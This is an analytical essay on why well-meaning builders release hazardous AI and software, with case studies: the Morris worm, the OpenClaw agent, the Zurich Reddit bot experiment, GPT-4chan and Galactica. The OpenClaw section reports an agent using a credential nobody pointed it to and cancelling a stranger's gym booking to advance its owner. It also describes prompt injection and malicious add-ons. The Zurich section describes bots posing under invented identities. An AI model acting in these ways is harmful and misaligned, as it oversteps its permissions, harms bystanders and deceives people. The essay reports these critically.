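# Why hazardous AI systems get built by people who never intended harm

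## What it means to build something hazardous without meaning harm

People who release an AI system that later hurts someone usually say they meant well, and the evidence often supports this. The puzzle is why so many people who didn't want to cause harm built systems that could foreseeably do so.

A hazardous system is one that can foreseeably cause serious harm through error, misuse or its own unplanned actions, whether or not any harm has yet occurred. Examples include a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, a scoring formula that cuts a disabled person's care, and a voice generator that fraudsters use. Developers can build any of these without intending harm.

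A few terms come up in almost every case. A model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data, called weights, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. During training, a computer fits the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the model's outputs score well on a chosen measure. An evaluation is a test of what the model can do or tends to do. A safeguard is anything a developer adds to keep the model from causing harm, such as a filter that blocks certain requests. A release makes the system available to people outside the team that built it, as a product, a demo, code or downloadable weights.

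Each party's role also matters. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), separates developers, deployers and users. If OpenAI builds a customer-service chatbot for an insurance company on its GPT-5 model, OpenAI is the developer, the insurer is the deployer and the insurer's customers are the users. Each can know things the others don't.

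### Four states of mind

Criminal lawyers have had to work out what it means to cause harm without intending to. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute wrote for US state legislatures, defines four blameworthy states of mind. A person acts purposely when they consciously aim to cause the result, and knowingly when they are aware that the result is practically certain. They act recklessly when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently when they should be aware of such a risk but aren't. For recklessness and negligence, the lapse must also be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave, so everyday carelessness doesn't qualify. Harm that nobody in the person's position could have foreseen falls outside all four categories.

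These legal terms are also useful outside court. Few AI releases come close to a criminal charge, and calling a launch reckless in this sense does not accuse anyone of a crime.

Take an invented release. A small company puts out an app that tells parents how much medicine to give a sick child. One answer recommends ten times the right dose, and a baby ends up in hospital. Keep the app, the launch and the injury fixed, and vary only what the founder knew on launch day:

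- She wanted children to come to harm. This is purpose, and almost nobody is here.
- She had read an evaluation showing that about one answer in 2,000 would lead to a serious overdose, and she expected 10,000 questions in the first month. She wanted no one hurt, but she was practically certain that someone would be. This is knowledge.
- A tester had told her that the infant doses looked odd. She thought about it, decided that it was probably fine, and kept the launch date. This is recklessness.
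- It never crossed her mind to test infant doses, though any sensible maker of a medicine app would have. This is negligence.
- The team tested infant doses thoroughly and a pharmacist checked them, but a manufacturer had misprinted the strength on one batch of syrup. Nobody at the company could reasonably have seen that coming.

The arithmetic behind the case of knowledge matters for software in general. If each answer carries an independent chance *p* of serious harm, the chance of at least one such harm in *n* answers is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1 in 2,000, a trial of 100 answers has about a 5% chance of hurting someone. At 10,000 answers the chance is above 99%. So an error rate that is merely a risk in a pilot becomes a practical certainty after a wide release, with no change at all to the model. (Lawyers can argue about whether being sure of some unnamed victim is as bad as being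 sure of a particular one. It is hard to see why the unnamed victim should care.)

There may be no single answer to what a company knew, because its founder is only one of the people in it. A tester may know something the chief executive does not, which is part of what political theorists call the problem of many hands. A whole team may also have grown used to warning signs, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan named normalization of deviance.

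### Not knowing on purpose

In these terms, "we never intended harm" rules out only purpose. The builders may still have acted knowingly, recklessly or negligently, or simply been unlucky.

Parvin and Pollock (2020) argue in *Unintended by Design* that "unintended consequences" once meant results that nobody foresaw, but now often means results that people could easily foresee but that fell outside the developers' specialism. They go back to the sociologist Robert Merton's 1936 article on *unanticipated* consequences. Merton attributed these to ignorance, error, and "the imperious immediacy of interest", in which people want the immediate result so much that they don't consider the others. Later writers replaced "unanticipated" with "unintended", which obscured the category of harm that people anticipated and did not want, but went ahead with anyway.

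Parvin and Pollock offer little evidence about developers. Their main example is a coffee-shop conversation with an enthusiast for smart-city traffic control, a composite of their own encounters over the years, and it can't show how often developers foresee the harms they later call unintended. But however often that happens, intending a harm is different from anticipating it, and anyone who accepts "unintended" as a full defence overlooks the difference.

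A harder case is the developer who deliberately avoids learning that a system is hazardous. US courts call this wilful blindness, and the Supreme Court set out its limits in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent dispute over deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a French rival's fryer in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent markings. It copied everything but the cosmetic features, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that the design was a copy. He found no patent that the fryer infringed. The Court held that a jury could still treat Pentalpha as having known about the rival's patent. It required that a defendant both believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate action to avoid learning it, so indifference to a known risk was not enough.

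By the same test, a founder of the medicine app who drops the infant-dose evaluation because the team ran out of time is negligent, or reckless if she saw the danger. If she instead tells the tester to leave infants out because she strongly suspects the infant doses are wrong, she is wilfully blind, and on the Court's reasoning she is about as culpable as if she had read the results. The two cases look identical from outside because both are missing the same evaluation. Only a record of why it is missing can distinguish them, and, as Hoffmann notes, outsiders generally can't see how developers and deployers reached their decisions.

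### What the incident counts can tell

The main public record of AI harm is the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection built largely on press reports. Hoffmann reported in October 2025 that it had indexed more than 1,200 harms and near misses. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 the year before. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) reports that the database's numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026.

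Hoffmann read more than 200 of these incidents closely, identified six mechanisms of harm, then checked these against a random sample of 200.

| Mechanism | How the harm comes about | Who means harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | A developer builds a system for a harmful task, such as an app that fakes nude images of real people | The developer, and usually the user |
| Misuse | Someone turns an ordinary system to a harmful end | The user |
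| Attack | Someone manipulates the system or breaks through its safeguards | The attacker |
| AI failure | The system errs, malfunctions or produces biased output | Nobody |
| Failure of human oversight | The person who should catch the system's mistake doesn't | Nobody |
| Integration harm | The system works as planned, in a setting that it doesn't suit | Nobody |

Hoffmann classifies misuse and attacks as intentional harm, which is right if the question is whether anyone intended it. But in five of the six mechanisms, the developer may not have intended any harm. In 2023, for example, users of the forum 4chan made hateful imitations of celebrities' voices with a speech model from ElevenLabs, a company that had not intended that harm.

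AI failure was by far the most common mechanism, contributing to 89 of the 200 sampled incidents. One of Hoffmann's cases is an algorithm that set home-care hours for disabled people in Arkansas. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and got the calculation wrong for more than 19% of the people in the programme. They complained, but neither the state agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. This plausibly began as negligence. Whether it became recklessness depends on who read the complaints and how they interpreted them.

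Human checks can fail just as badly. The testing company ETS used voice recognition to catch people who sat English exams in place of visa applicants in Britain, and over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Two staff members had to agree before ETS invalidated a result. ETS still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests, and the government cancelled visas based on those decisions.

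Integration harm is the hardest to foresee because the system works as intended. Starbucks adopted an algorithm that matched shifts to predicted store traffic, which left staff with short notice and hours that swung from week to week. Hoffmann thinks it unlikely that the company wanted to cause hardship. It considered costs but not its workers' needs, which is very close to Merton's immediacy of interest.

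Hoffmann finds that most incidents come from the unintentional mechanisms. This finding depends partly on her rule that, when negligence or reckless disregard is hard to distinguish from intent, the harm is assumed to be unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise. In another 48 of the 200 incidents, she could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary model or built one to do harm.

A second count, which defines intent differently, comes from an automated classification in the AI Incident Database. Based on a taxonomy from MIT, it labels 560 incidents unintentional, 416 intentional and 12 neither. A harm is classed as intentional if it is an *expected* outcome of pursuing some goal. The overdoses that the founder knew were coming would count as intentional under this definition, though she wanted none of them.

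The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the share of AI incidents classified as intentional rose every year from 2021 to 2025. This is weak evidence that developers are turning malicious. The share involving fraud, scams and manipulation rose over the same years, and systems that generate images, video or voices now figure in around half of all reported incidents. Much of the increase therefore probably comes from users. The classifications were also made by a language model, and the initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes spot-checks but no completed validation study.

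### Hindsight, and the cases that went wrong

Anyone who judges what a developer should have foreseen already knows what happened, and that knowledge is difficult to set aside.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how hindsight affects judgments of negligence by playing 76 Stanford undergraduates a taped story about a drawbridge in Duluth. One group heard a planning committee consider whether to pay for a winter operator, who could raise the bridge if a flood threatened. Another heard parallel evidence at a trial, after the city had declined to pay and a flood had damaged a bakery. All the students had to apply the American judge Learned Hand's rule that leaving out a precaution is negligent if it costs less than the probability of the injury multiplied by the size of the loss. Three quarters of those who heard the committee thought a flood too unlikely to justify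 the operator. Most of those who heard the trial found the city's decision negligent, and they gave a higher probability of a flood. In a third group, the judge warned the students about hindsight and told them to consider how else things might have gone, but this made no significant difference.

Professionals seem to be prone to hindsight bias too. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a 2016 experiment in which 84 German judges read about a case either with or without its outcome. Those who knew the outcome found the harm more foreseeable and were more willing to call the conduct negligent. But the size of the effect is less certain than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful attempt to repeat the 1975 experiment that launched this research, with 890 participants, and two failed ones.

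For AI cases this means that a tester's worried email looks damning after an injury, when before the launch it may have been one of forty emails, most of them about nothing. So evidence from before the harm deserves more weight on the question of what people knew:

- Leaked messages usually date from before the outcome, but the leaker picks which ones the public sees.
- Court filings can contain internal documents of the same kind. The complaint around them is one side's allegation until a court tests it.
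- Postmortems, in which a company explains its own failure, are often the best source on what went wrong technically. The company writes them afterwards, with a reputation and perhaps a lawsuit to protect.
- Interviews are good on motive, and memory revises motive.
- Experiments can hold everything fixed except one factor, at the price of putting volunteers in a simplified situation where little is at stake (the Duluth bridge again).

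The other bias comes from studying disasters. The incident database depends on journalists, so Hoffmann expects it to overrepresent whatever grabs attention and undercount dull things like integration harm. Its editors' research choices also affect which incidents it includes. Atherton says the 2026 records contain a cluster of incidents from Kosovo partly because he looked for older local reports there, and he warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often incidents occur.

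Case histories of harmful launches almost never record how often staff raised concerns before harmless ones, because nobody writes up the launch where a worried engineer turned out to be mistaken. Better reporting of harm wouldn't fix this. Suppose staff had raised concerns before nine out of ten harmful launches. If they had also raised concerns before 900 out of 1,000 harmless launches, the warnings would carry no information about which launches would go wrong, so they wouldn't be evidence that companies ignore good warnings. Case histories can show how a harm came about, step by step, but not how often the same steps end well.

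### Telling whether an intervention worked

These gaps also make it easy to overestimate the effect of an intervention such as a law, a code of ethics or a staff protest. If a regulator starts requiring a pharmacist's approval for medicine apps and reported overdoses then fall, five questions need answers before the rule can be credited with the drop.

1. Did an observable decision change? A delayed launch, a withdrawn feature or a new test that can block a release would count. A pledge wouldn't, and neither would a survey in which developers say that they now care more about safety.
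2. Did the change follow the intervention? Companies under pressure sometimes announce what they had already scheduled, so the dates matter.
3. Is there another explanation? The app's maker may have run short of money, or a newer model may have stopped making the error. It helps to compare similar developers whom the rule did not cover.
4. Did it last? A feature that disappears during a week of bad press can be back in six months under another name.
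5. Did the harm simply move elsewhere? If the app leaves the official store and the same code turns up on a site with no pharmacist, parents get the same wrong dose.

An intervention that changed no decision deserves no credit. If the change faded or pushed some of the harm elsewhere, the result is harder to judge, because the intervention did alter what one developer did for a while. Whether that was worth the effort depends on how many people were using the app during that time.

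## Curiosity and hobby projects

A hobby project starts because somebody finds a problem interesting. It has no customers, launch date or manager, so nobody asks the questions a company's lawyers or testers might ask.

The reward for a hobby project is getting the program to run. Until then, the builder tends to put off asking how people will use it, because it may never exist. Once it runs, the exciting part is over, and the remaining work (access controls, tests, instructions for strangers) is an unpaid chore. The builder can also now put the code online, where making a thousand copies is as easy as making one. Serious discussion of how people will use the program may therefore not start until strangers already have it.

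### "Technically sweet"

The best-known description of this habit comes from J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who ran the Los Alamos laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission held hearings on his security clearance, partly because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb, a weapon hundreds of times as powerful. In October 1949 an advisory committee he chaired had recommended against a crash programme to build it, when nobody had a design that looked likely to work. By early 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had found one.

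Oppenheimer testified that when you see something "technically sweet", "you go ahead and do it" and argue about its use only after the technical success. He was explaining why he had changed his mind about the hydrogen bomb, though people often quote the line as a remark about Hiroshima. He said he could hardly imagine his committee's 1949 report having the same tone if the committee had known then what it learned by early 1951. He cited the atomic bomb as a precedent, saying that he didn't think anybody had opposed making it and that the debates came afterwards.

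Oppenheimer was testifying in his own defence, and it suited him to say that a better design had changed his mind. (The commission revoked his clearance anyway. The Department of Energy's *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts* notes that the energy secretary vacated the decision in 2022.) Still, his committee had also objected to the hydrogen bomb on moral grounds, and a better design did not address those objections.

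At least one scientist at Los Alamos acted on his doubts before the atomic bomb worked. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, had joined because he feared that Germany would build one first. The biography *Joseph Rotblat* quotes him as saying that he was very unhappy about the work, but stayed because he couldn't be sure the Germans would not find a shortcut. When he learned towards the end of 1944 that they had abandoned their project long before, he resigned and went back to England.

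Rotblat left the bomb project when his reason for joining it turned out to be false, although the physics was as interesting as before. In a 1985 essay he wrote that colleagues who stayed most often gave scientific curiosity as their reason. They wanted to see whether the calculations would come true, and thought the debate about use should wait until after the test. Rotblat shared that curiosity, but it did not keep him there. His departure had no visible effect on the bomb, and a project with hundreds of scientists can lose one. A hobby project usually can't, so a lone builder's second thoughts matter far more, provided they come before the release.

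### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student in computer science at Cornell, released a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. The worm had two parts, a short probe that broke into a machine and a much larger body that the probe then fetched (Meredith, 1989, *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm*). It got in through flaws and features of the UNIX operating system and by guessing passwords, since many people choose common words for them. It reached MIT, the Rand Corporation and Berkeley, among others.

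The fullest account of Morris's aims is in *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which a federal appeals court upheld his conviction. According to the ruling, he wanted to exploit the defects he had found to show how inadequate network security was. He meant the worm to spread widely, use little computing time and escape notice.

Morris didn't want copies of the worm to pile up on one machine, so he had each arriving copy check whether the computer already carried the worm and normally stop if it did. He then realized that an administrator could protect a computer by making it falsely report that it already had the worm. To defeat this, he programmed the worm to copy itself anyway on every seventh "yes". He badly underestimated how often copies would check the same machine.

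A simple model shows why one in seven was too high a rate for reinfection. Suppose the worm is already on every machine it can reach, *N* copies are running, and each checks *r* machines an hour. About *rN*/7 new copies then appear every hour and start checking too, so the number of copies grows exponentially. At seven checks an hour, it doubles about every 40 minutes. The safeguard slows this growth but doesn't stop it. In November 1988 the extra copies slowed many computers until they were useless. Morris and a friend at Harvard sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

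Most retellings say the worm infected 6,000 machines. Paul Graham, a friend of Morris's who was then a graduate student at Harvard, explained in his essay *The Submarine* (2005) that someone had guessed that the internet had about 60,000 computers and that the worm might have infected a tenth of them. Nobody could check, because the cure was to restart the machine, which destroyed the traces. The damage figures were no more reliable. Geymont (1989), in *WORM Commision Finds Morris Responsible*, reports that the Cornell inquiry considered one estimate, of about $96 million, grossly exaggerated and self-serving.

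The commission of inquiry had to judge Morris's intent without interviewing him, because he declined on his lawyer's advice. It also couldn't reach Graham, who had emailed Morris a week before the release to ask for news of "the brilliant project". Working from computer files, phone records and interviews with other people, the commission found "reckless disregard" of the probable consequences and called the release "a juvenile act". It could only speculate about motive, suggesting "a hacker completely absorbed with his creation" who had no explicit purpose in mind. It rejected the argument that he had intended to raise awareness of security.

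The commission called Morris's act "reckless", and the word seems right in the Model Penal Code's sense too. The best evidence is the one-in-seven rule. Morris had seen that overcrowding was a danger, because he wrote a check against it, but he then used the rule to weaken that check and make the worm harder to stop. The commission did think the act was out of character, given his earlier efforts to improve security, and Meredith reports its finding that his peers and mentors had given him no clear guidance on what to do with the flaws he discovered.

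The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Gives Report on Computer Prank* summed up the commission's view of the worm as neither the creation of a genius nor the act of a criminal. A jury nevertheless convicted Morris in January 1990. He received three years' probation, community service and a fine of about $10,000. The appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove only that he meant to enter the computers without authorisation, not that he meant to cause damage.

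### OpenClaw

The programmer Peter Steinberger made the AI agent OpenClaw for himself after selling the software company he had spent 13 years building. An AI agent gives a language model tools so that it can act on a computer as well as answer questions. OpenClaw runs on its owner's machine and takes instructions through WhatsApp, Telegram and other chat apps.

He tells the story in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, an interview from early 2026. He had wanted a personal assistant since April 2025 but assumed that the big AI labs would build one. In November it still didn't exist, which annoyed him, so he "just prompted it into existence". The first version took an hour to build. It passed his WhatsApp messages to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and sent back the replies.

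On a trip to Marrakesh, Steinberger absent-mindedly sent the agent a voice message, which he had never built the program to handle, and it replied. The agent had worked out the file type, converted the recording, found an OpenAI key on his computer and used the key to send the recording for transcription. Steinberger was understandably amazed. But the agent had also used a credential that nobody had pointed it to, and had sent a private recording to an outside company. Someone who tricks such an agent can get it to do the same for them.

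His account of his motives has been consistent. He told Fridman that he had never had so much fun on a project, and that rivals lost because "they all take themselves too serious". To Heath (2026) he said "I do this because it's fun", adding that he felt he could change a lot of things. Interviews can flatter a motive, but his conduct fits this one. He gave the software away, and Fortune (2026) reports that he came close to deleting it when a dispute over its name, on top of the sudden fame and the legal and security work, had exhausted him. (The name was Clawdbot, which Anthropic thought too close to its model Claude. It became Moltbot, then OpenClaw.)

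Around New Year he put his own bot into a public chat room with what he called "no security". He hadn't yet built a sandbox, a sealed-off space where a program can run without touching the rest of the machine, and had just told the bot to listen only to him. Strangers tried to hack it while he kept working in front of them, and he says this was when people understood what it could do. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows AI tools on his blog, says the first change to the code was saved on 25 November 2025. Less than three months later the project had 600 contributors and 196,000 stars, which users of the code-sharing site GitHub give to bookmark projects they like.

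The hazard comes mainly from what the agent can access. Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, explains that by default the agent inherits the privileges of the user account that installs it. It can then open any file its owner can, including stored keys to the owner's other services. An attacker who takes over the agent gets the same access. IMDA counts more than ten known flaws rated critical.

Some of these problems are old. A researcher told 404 Media that every flaw he had found was of a kind that had affected ordinary software for decades. Attackers can also exploit the model itself. In prompt injection, they hide instructions in text that the agent reads, and the agent follows them. They can also hide malicious code in "skills", which are add-ons that people download from a public store called ClawHub. Krebs on Security (2026) describes an experiment in which the researcher O'Reilly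 showed how easily such an attack could succeed.

Steinberger answered his critics in the Fridman interview, and some of his answers are more convincing than others. Many early reports concerned people who had put the control panel on the public internet, against his written instructions. The reports annoyed him at first, but he then accepted that if his settings allowed this, it counted as a flaw. By version 2.0, the software refused outside connections unless the owner had set up authentication. This change protects people who never read the instructions.

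He also argued that OpenClaw is not much different from a coding agent running with its permission checks off, which is how every engineer he knows works. That may well be true of engineers, but he described newcomers who asked him what a terminal was and installed OpenClaw even after he told them they shouldn't be using it.

Steinberger's other main answer was that the risk is much smaller if the owner keeps the agent on a private network and is the only person who talks to it. This does reduce the risk, but an assistant that reads email and web pages still takes in text from strangers, and prompt injection works through that text no matter who gives the orders. Steinberger concedes that the problem is unsolved. He recommends the strongest models because they are better at resisting prompt injection, but he agreed with Fridman that a stronger model can also do more damage if an attack succeeds.

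Version 2.0 came out at the end of August 2026. OpenClaw's announcement says that the team cut or simplified much of the configuration and moved the rest out of the initial setup, so that people could start talking to their agent sooner. The main protections stayed optional:

- The sandbox is off by default, according to the project's own documentation, OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*.
- Commands run directly on the owner's machine, and the agent does not ask permission first.
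- A new store for passwords and keys does not encrypt them on disk, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026).

OpenClaw deliberately omits permission prompts by default. An earlier version of its security guide calls this "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself", where UX means the design of the user's experience. The choice is defensible, because an assistant that asks before every command isn't much help, and the guide also offers a locked-down configuration that users can copy. But a default mostly affects people who don't know they can change it. Steinberger was telling beginners to wait at the start of the year, but by August the project had removed some of the steps that might have made them do so.

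Steinberger knew about these dangers and wrote warnings about them, so he wasn't negligent in the sense of never having considered them. It is harder to say whether the risk was justified, and the answer may depend on who bears it. An engineer who read the warnings and accepted the risk has little to complain about, but other people never got that choice. Willison quotes a message from August 2026 in which an OpenClaw agent reports that an Australian gym's booking site let anyone cancel anyone else's reservation. The agent had tested this by cancelling the reservation of the person at the top of the waiting list, which moved the agent's owner from fourth place to third.

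### From weeks to an hour

| | Morris worm | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| First working version | A few weeks | About an hour |
| Who wrote the code | One student who knew UNIX's flaws well | One programmer directing AI agents, often four to ten at once |
| How it spread | It copied itself | People chose to install it |
| Known reach | Perhaps 6,000 machines, on a guess | 196,000 stars in under three months; a star is not an installation |
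| How to stop it | Restart the machine and close the holes | Each owner has to remove it, and the code stays public |

Building such systems came to require far less skill and time. Morris needed rare knowledge and several weeks. Steinberger is also highly skilled, but he spent an hour connecting a chat app to an agent that another company had already built, which a much weaker programmer could have done.

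The speed at which hobby projects spread has changed less than one might expect. In 1988 the Morris worm crossed the country in a night, faster than any program that people have to install themselves. But the number of machines within reach has grown from roughly 60,000 to billions, and people have become more willing to help. Computer owners wanted the worm gone, whereas OpenClaw's users gave it their passwords because it was useful. A hazardous hobby project is harder to withdraw when the people at risk want to keep it.

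Repairs are also faster now. The OpenClaw project says it shipped 106 releases, about one every two days, in the 230 days before work on 2.0 slowed the pace, and that 933 people contributed to 2.0.

### The case for curiosity

The people who found OpenClaw's flaws were often curious too. Steinberger complained that too few of them sent fixes along with their criticism, but he welcomed the free research and more or less hired one researcher who did send a fix. The security firm Trail of Bits later audited the code. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports 24 confirmed flaws, two of high severity and none critical, and says the project has repaired everything it could act on. One lesson was that software must recheck permissions while an agent works, so that an owner can stop a task already under way by withdrawing access. But an audit of this kind finds bugs, and the project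 doesn't regard its defaults as bugs. Perry was still warning companies about OpenClaw in November, in *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams* (2026).

Steinberger also thinks it may be good that the alarm over OpenClaw and its agents' chatter came in 2026 rather than in 2030, when AI could be actually scary. Small early failures can teach people things that planning would not. The Morris worm can be defended in a similar way, because within weeks of it the US government had funded the first national team for responding to computer emergencies, at Carnegie Mellon University.

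The Cornell commission rejected this kind of argument. It said that UNIX's weaknesses were already well known, and that society does not condone burglary on the grounds that it makes people think about locks. That seems right about the worm, which Morris could have tested on a few machines whose owners had agreed. The objection is weaker against OpenClaw, whose users mostly volunteered, and it hardly applies to a researcher who takes a program apart and reports its flaws. All of these people were curious, but the worm did its damage because Morris tested his idea on thousands of computers without their owners' consent.

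## Calling a risky system research

No committee reviewed the Morris worm before its release, because Morris didn't ask one to. Universities and large companies have people whose job is to ask who a project might hurt, but how closely they look depends partly on what its builders call it. Software that would get close scrutiny as a product often gets less under a research label, when its builders present it as an experiment, a preview or a study.

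The label "research" is often accurate, but problems arise when people who accept it settle for a lighter review, expect the users to be experts, treat a disclaimer as a safeguard, or count on withdrawing the system if something goes wrong. Four cases from 2022 to 2025 illustrate these assumptions, though none fits perfectly.

### A lighter review: the Zurich experiment

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and mark any reply that changes their mind. Researchers at the University of Zurich had language models write replies, posted them from dozens of accounts without disclosing that AI wrote them, and counted the marks they received. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* reports that the experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025 and that the researchers read the comments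 before posting them, to keep out anything harmful. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports that they posted more than 1,700 comments.

Many of the replies relied on invented identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* revealed that the bots posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers falsely told the models that the forum's users had given informed consent. iAfrica reports that a draft paper rated the AI comments three to six times more persuasive than human ones. Some of that advantage may have come from the invented identities, since an honest commenter can't pose as whoever would be most convincing.

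A university spokeswoman told The Washington Post (2025) that the ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences had reviewed the project the year before. The project consisted of four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarization, one of which used chatbots in online forums. The committee warned that this experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its decisions were not legally binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. This is a much weaker check than the one on a drug trial, which can't start until a committee approves it.

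The researchers told the forum's moderators only afterwards, so the moderators had no chance to refuse. In an email quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, the researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments and argued that the topic's importance justified it. The moderators had helped more than a dozen academic teams, and they pointed to an OpenAI experiment that used an offline archive of the forum, as Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users* recounts. An archive can't show whether a living person changes their mind, but the Zurich team could have recruited volunteers to argue with a chatbot.

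Reddit banned the accounts and said it would make formal legal demands. The university stood by its approval but gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Vice's *AI Chatbots Just Ran a Mind-Control Experiment on Reddit* reports that the researchers decided not to publish and the committee promised stricter oversight. Withholding the results is an odd remedy, because it does nothing for the users who took part unknowingly and deprives the public of whatever the experiment found.

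The Zurich team's plan to run undisclosed bots on Reddit faced a lighter review than a drug trial would, but marketers run such bots there without any ethics committee reading their plans. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that the team called its project research to avoid scrutiny.

### An expert audience: GPT-4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who explains machine learning papers on YouTube, released what he called "the most horrible model on the internet". He had further trained an openly available language model on 134.5 million posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board (Mellor, 2022, *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*). Many of the board's users post racist and antisemitic messages, which the model learned to imitate. The university teaching case *Automated Trolling* identifies the public research dataset that the posts came from.

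Kilcher then had bots running the model post on the same board. They wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days, according to Andrey Kurenkov's account in The Gradient. Engadget's *AI trained on 4chan's most hateful board is just as toxic* reports that many users took about two days to realize something was wrong, and that they were still accusing each other of being bots days after Kilcher had stopped.

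He also put the trained model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and justified this by citing the model's value to academic research. Kurenkov agrees that it had some value, for instance in building hate speech detectors. But anyone could download it, and people did so more than 1,400 times before Hugging Face removed it. Several of them posted copies elsewhere.

The model's documentation strongly recommended against deploying it in the real world without understanding its behaviour and setting strict limits. This is sensible advice for a careful researcher, but others could ignore it, and Kilcher had already deployed the bots himself. He could have limited access to researchers by requiring people to contact him for the model, as he did for the bots' logs. To his credit, he consulted Hugging Face before the release, but its feature for restricting downloads wasn't ready.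 An employee later said the company should probably have asked him to wait.

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher, saw nothing wrong with building and testing such a model. She objected mainly to the free download, and added that no ethics board would have approved the bots. The Verge's *YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan’s pile o’ bile* (2022) quotes both criticisms. Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford then organised an open letter, which 360 people had signed by early July. The signatories accepted that someone might reasonably train a model on toxic speech to study it, but condemned Kilcher for posting the output deceptively. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* said that a letter against one independent researcher smelled of "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour".

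Kilcher replied that nobody had shown any concrete harm, that people on that board expect bots and foul language, and that he had withheld the bots' code, which was the hard part to build. The first point is weak, since he made it within days of the release and harm of this kind is hard to trace. The second is better, because another 30,000 vile posts may not have changed that board much. But it doesn't apply to the downloaded copies of the model, which people could use on any site. Withholding the code made that harder but didn't prevent it. Kilcher did tell The Verge that if he had to criticize himself, he would mostly criticize his decision to start the project at all.

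GPT-4chan is an awkward example of the research label because Kilcher used the label inconsistently. He treated the project as research when he defended the download, but rejected the label when critics raised research ethics and asked about consent. *The worst AI ever* reproduces his reply that he was a YouTuber and that this was "a prank and light-hearted trolling". Yet Kurenkov found messages on Kilcher's Discord server showing that he had at first planned to write a paper about the experiment.

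### A disclaimer in place of a safeguard: Galactica

Meta's Galactica was much closer to ordinary research. In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) wanted to help scientists cope with more papers than anyone can read. They trained a language model on 48 million papers, along with textbooks, encyclopedias and protein sequences, and hoped scientists would eventually ask such a model questions instead of using a search engine.

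In their paper, they acknowledged that the model's largest version scored low on a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, at 26%, though it beat its rivals. They also wrote that a way to verify a language model's output was critical before anyone used it in production. Meta nevertheless opened a demo to the public in November 2022.

Users quickly found that Galactica credited real scientists with papers that don't exist and linked to code that nobody had written. Vice's *Facebook pulls its new AI for science because it's broken and terrible* quotes Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, who said its answers to him were "wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative". Searches for "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing.

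The demo carried four disclaimers about hallucinations, which are falsehoods a model states confidently. In a statement that Willison reproduces, Ross Taylor, who led the project, later wrote that the overstretched team of eight had released the model "without checks". He said they had assumed good faith and hoped people would explore the model "warts and all", but "obviously this didn't work".

Readers who see a disclaimer know that some answers are false, but not which ones. Black could spot an invented paper in his own field, but a student new to it would have had to look up every reference. Taylor told Lambert, in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, that the team had raised the demo's "temperature", a setting that controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words. This improved the prose but made the citations less accurate.

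Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president of AI research, said a year later that Galactica was "absolutely a research project" with a "low-key release", and that people had brought a "product expectation" to it (VentureBeat, *What Meta learned from Galactica*, 2023). But Meta had encouraged that expectation. On launch day its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, promised in a tweet quoted on Hasnain's blog that Galactica would turn a typed prompt into "a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". He also compared it to driver assistance, which reduces a driver's effort without replacing the driver, according to Towards AI. That description was fairer, but it still assumed that users would check what Galactica wrote.

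Meta took the demo down after three days, saying it had been "paused." LeCun complained that people could no longer have fun "by casually misusing it. Happy?" Pineau said Meta didn't want to mislead anyone into relying on the demo. Taylor hinted to Lambert that there was more to the story but said he wasn't sure he could tell it, so the full reason remains unclear.

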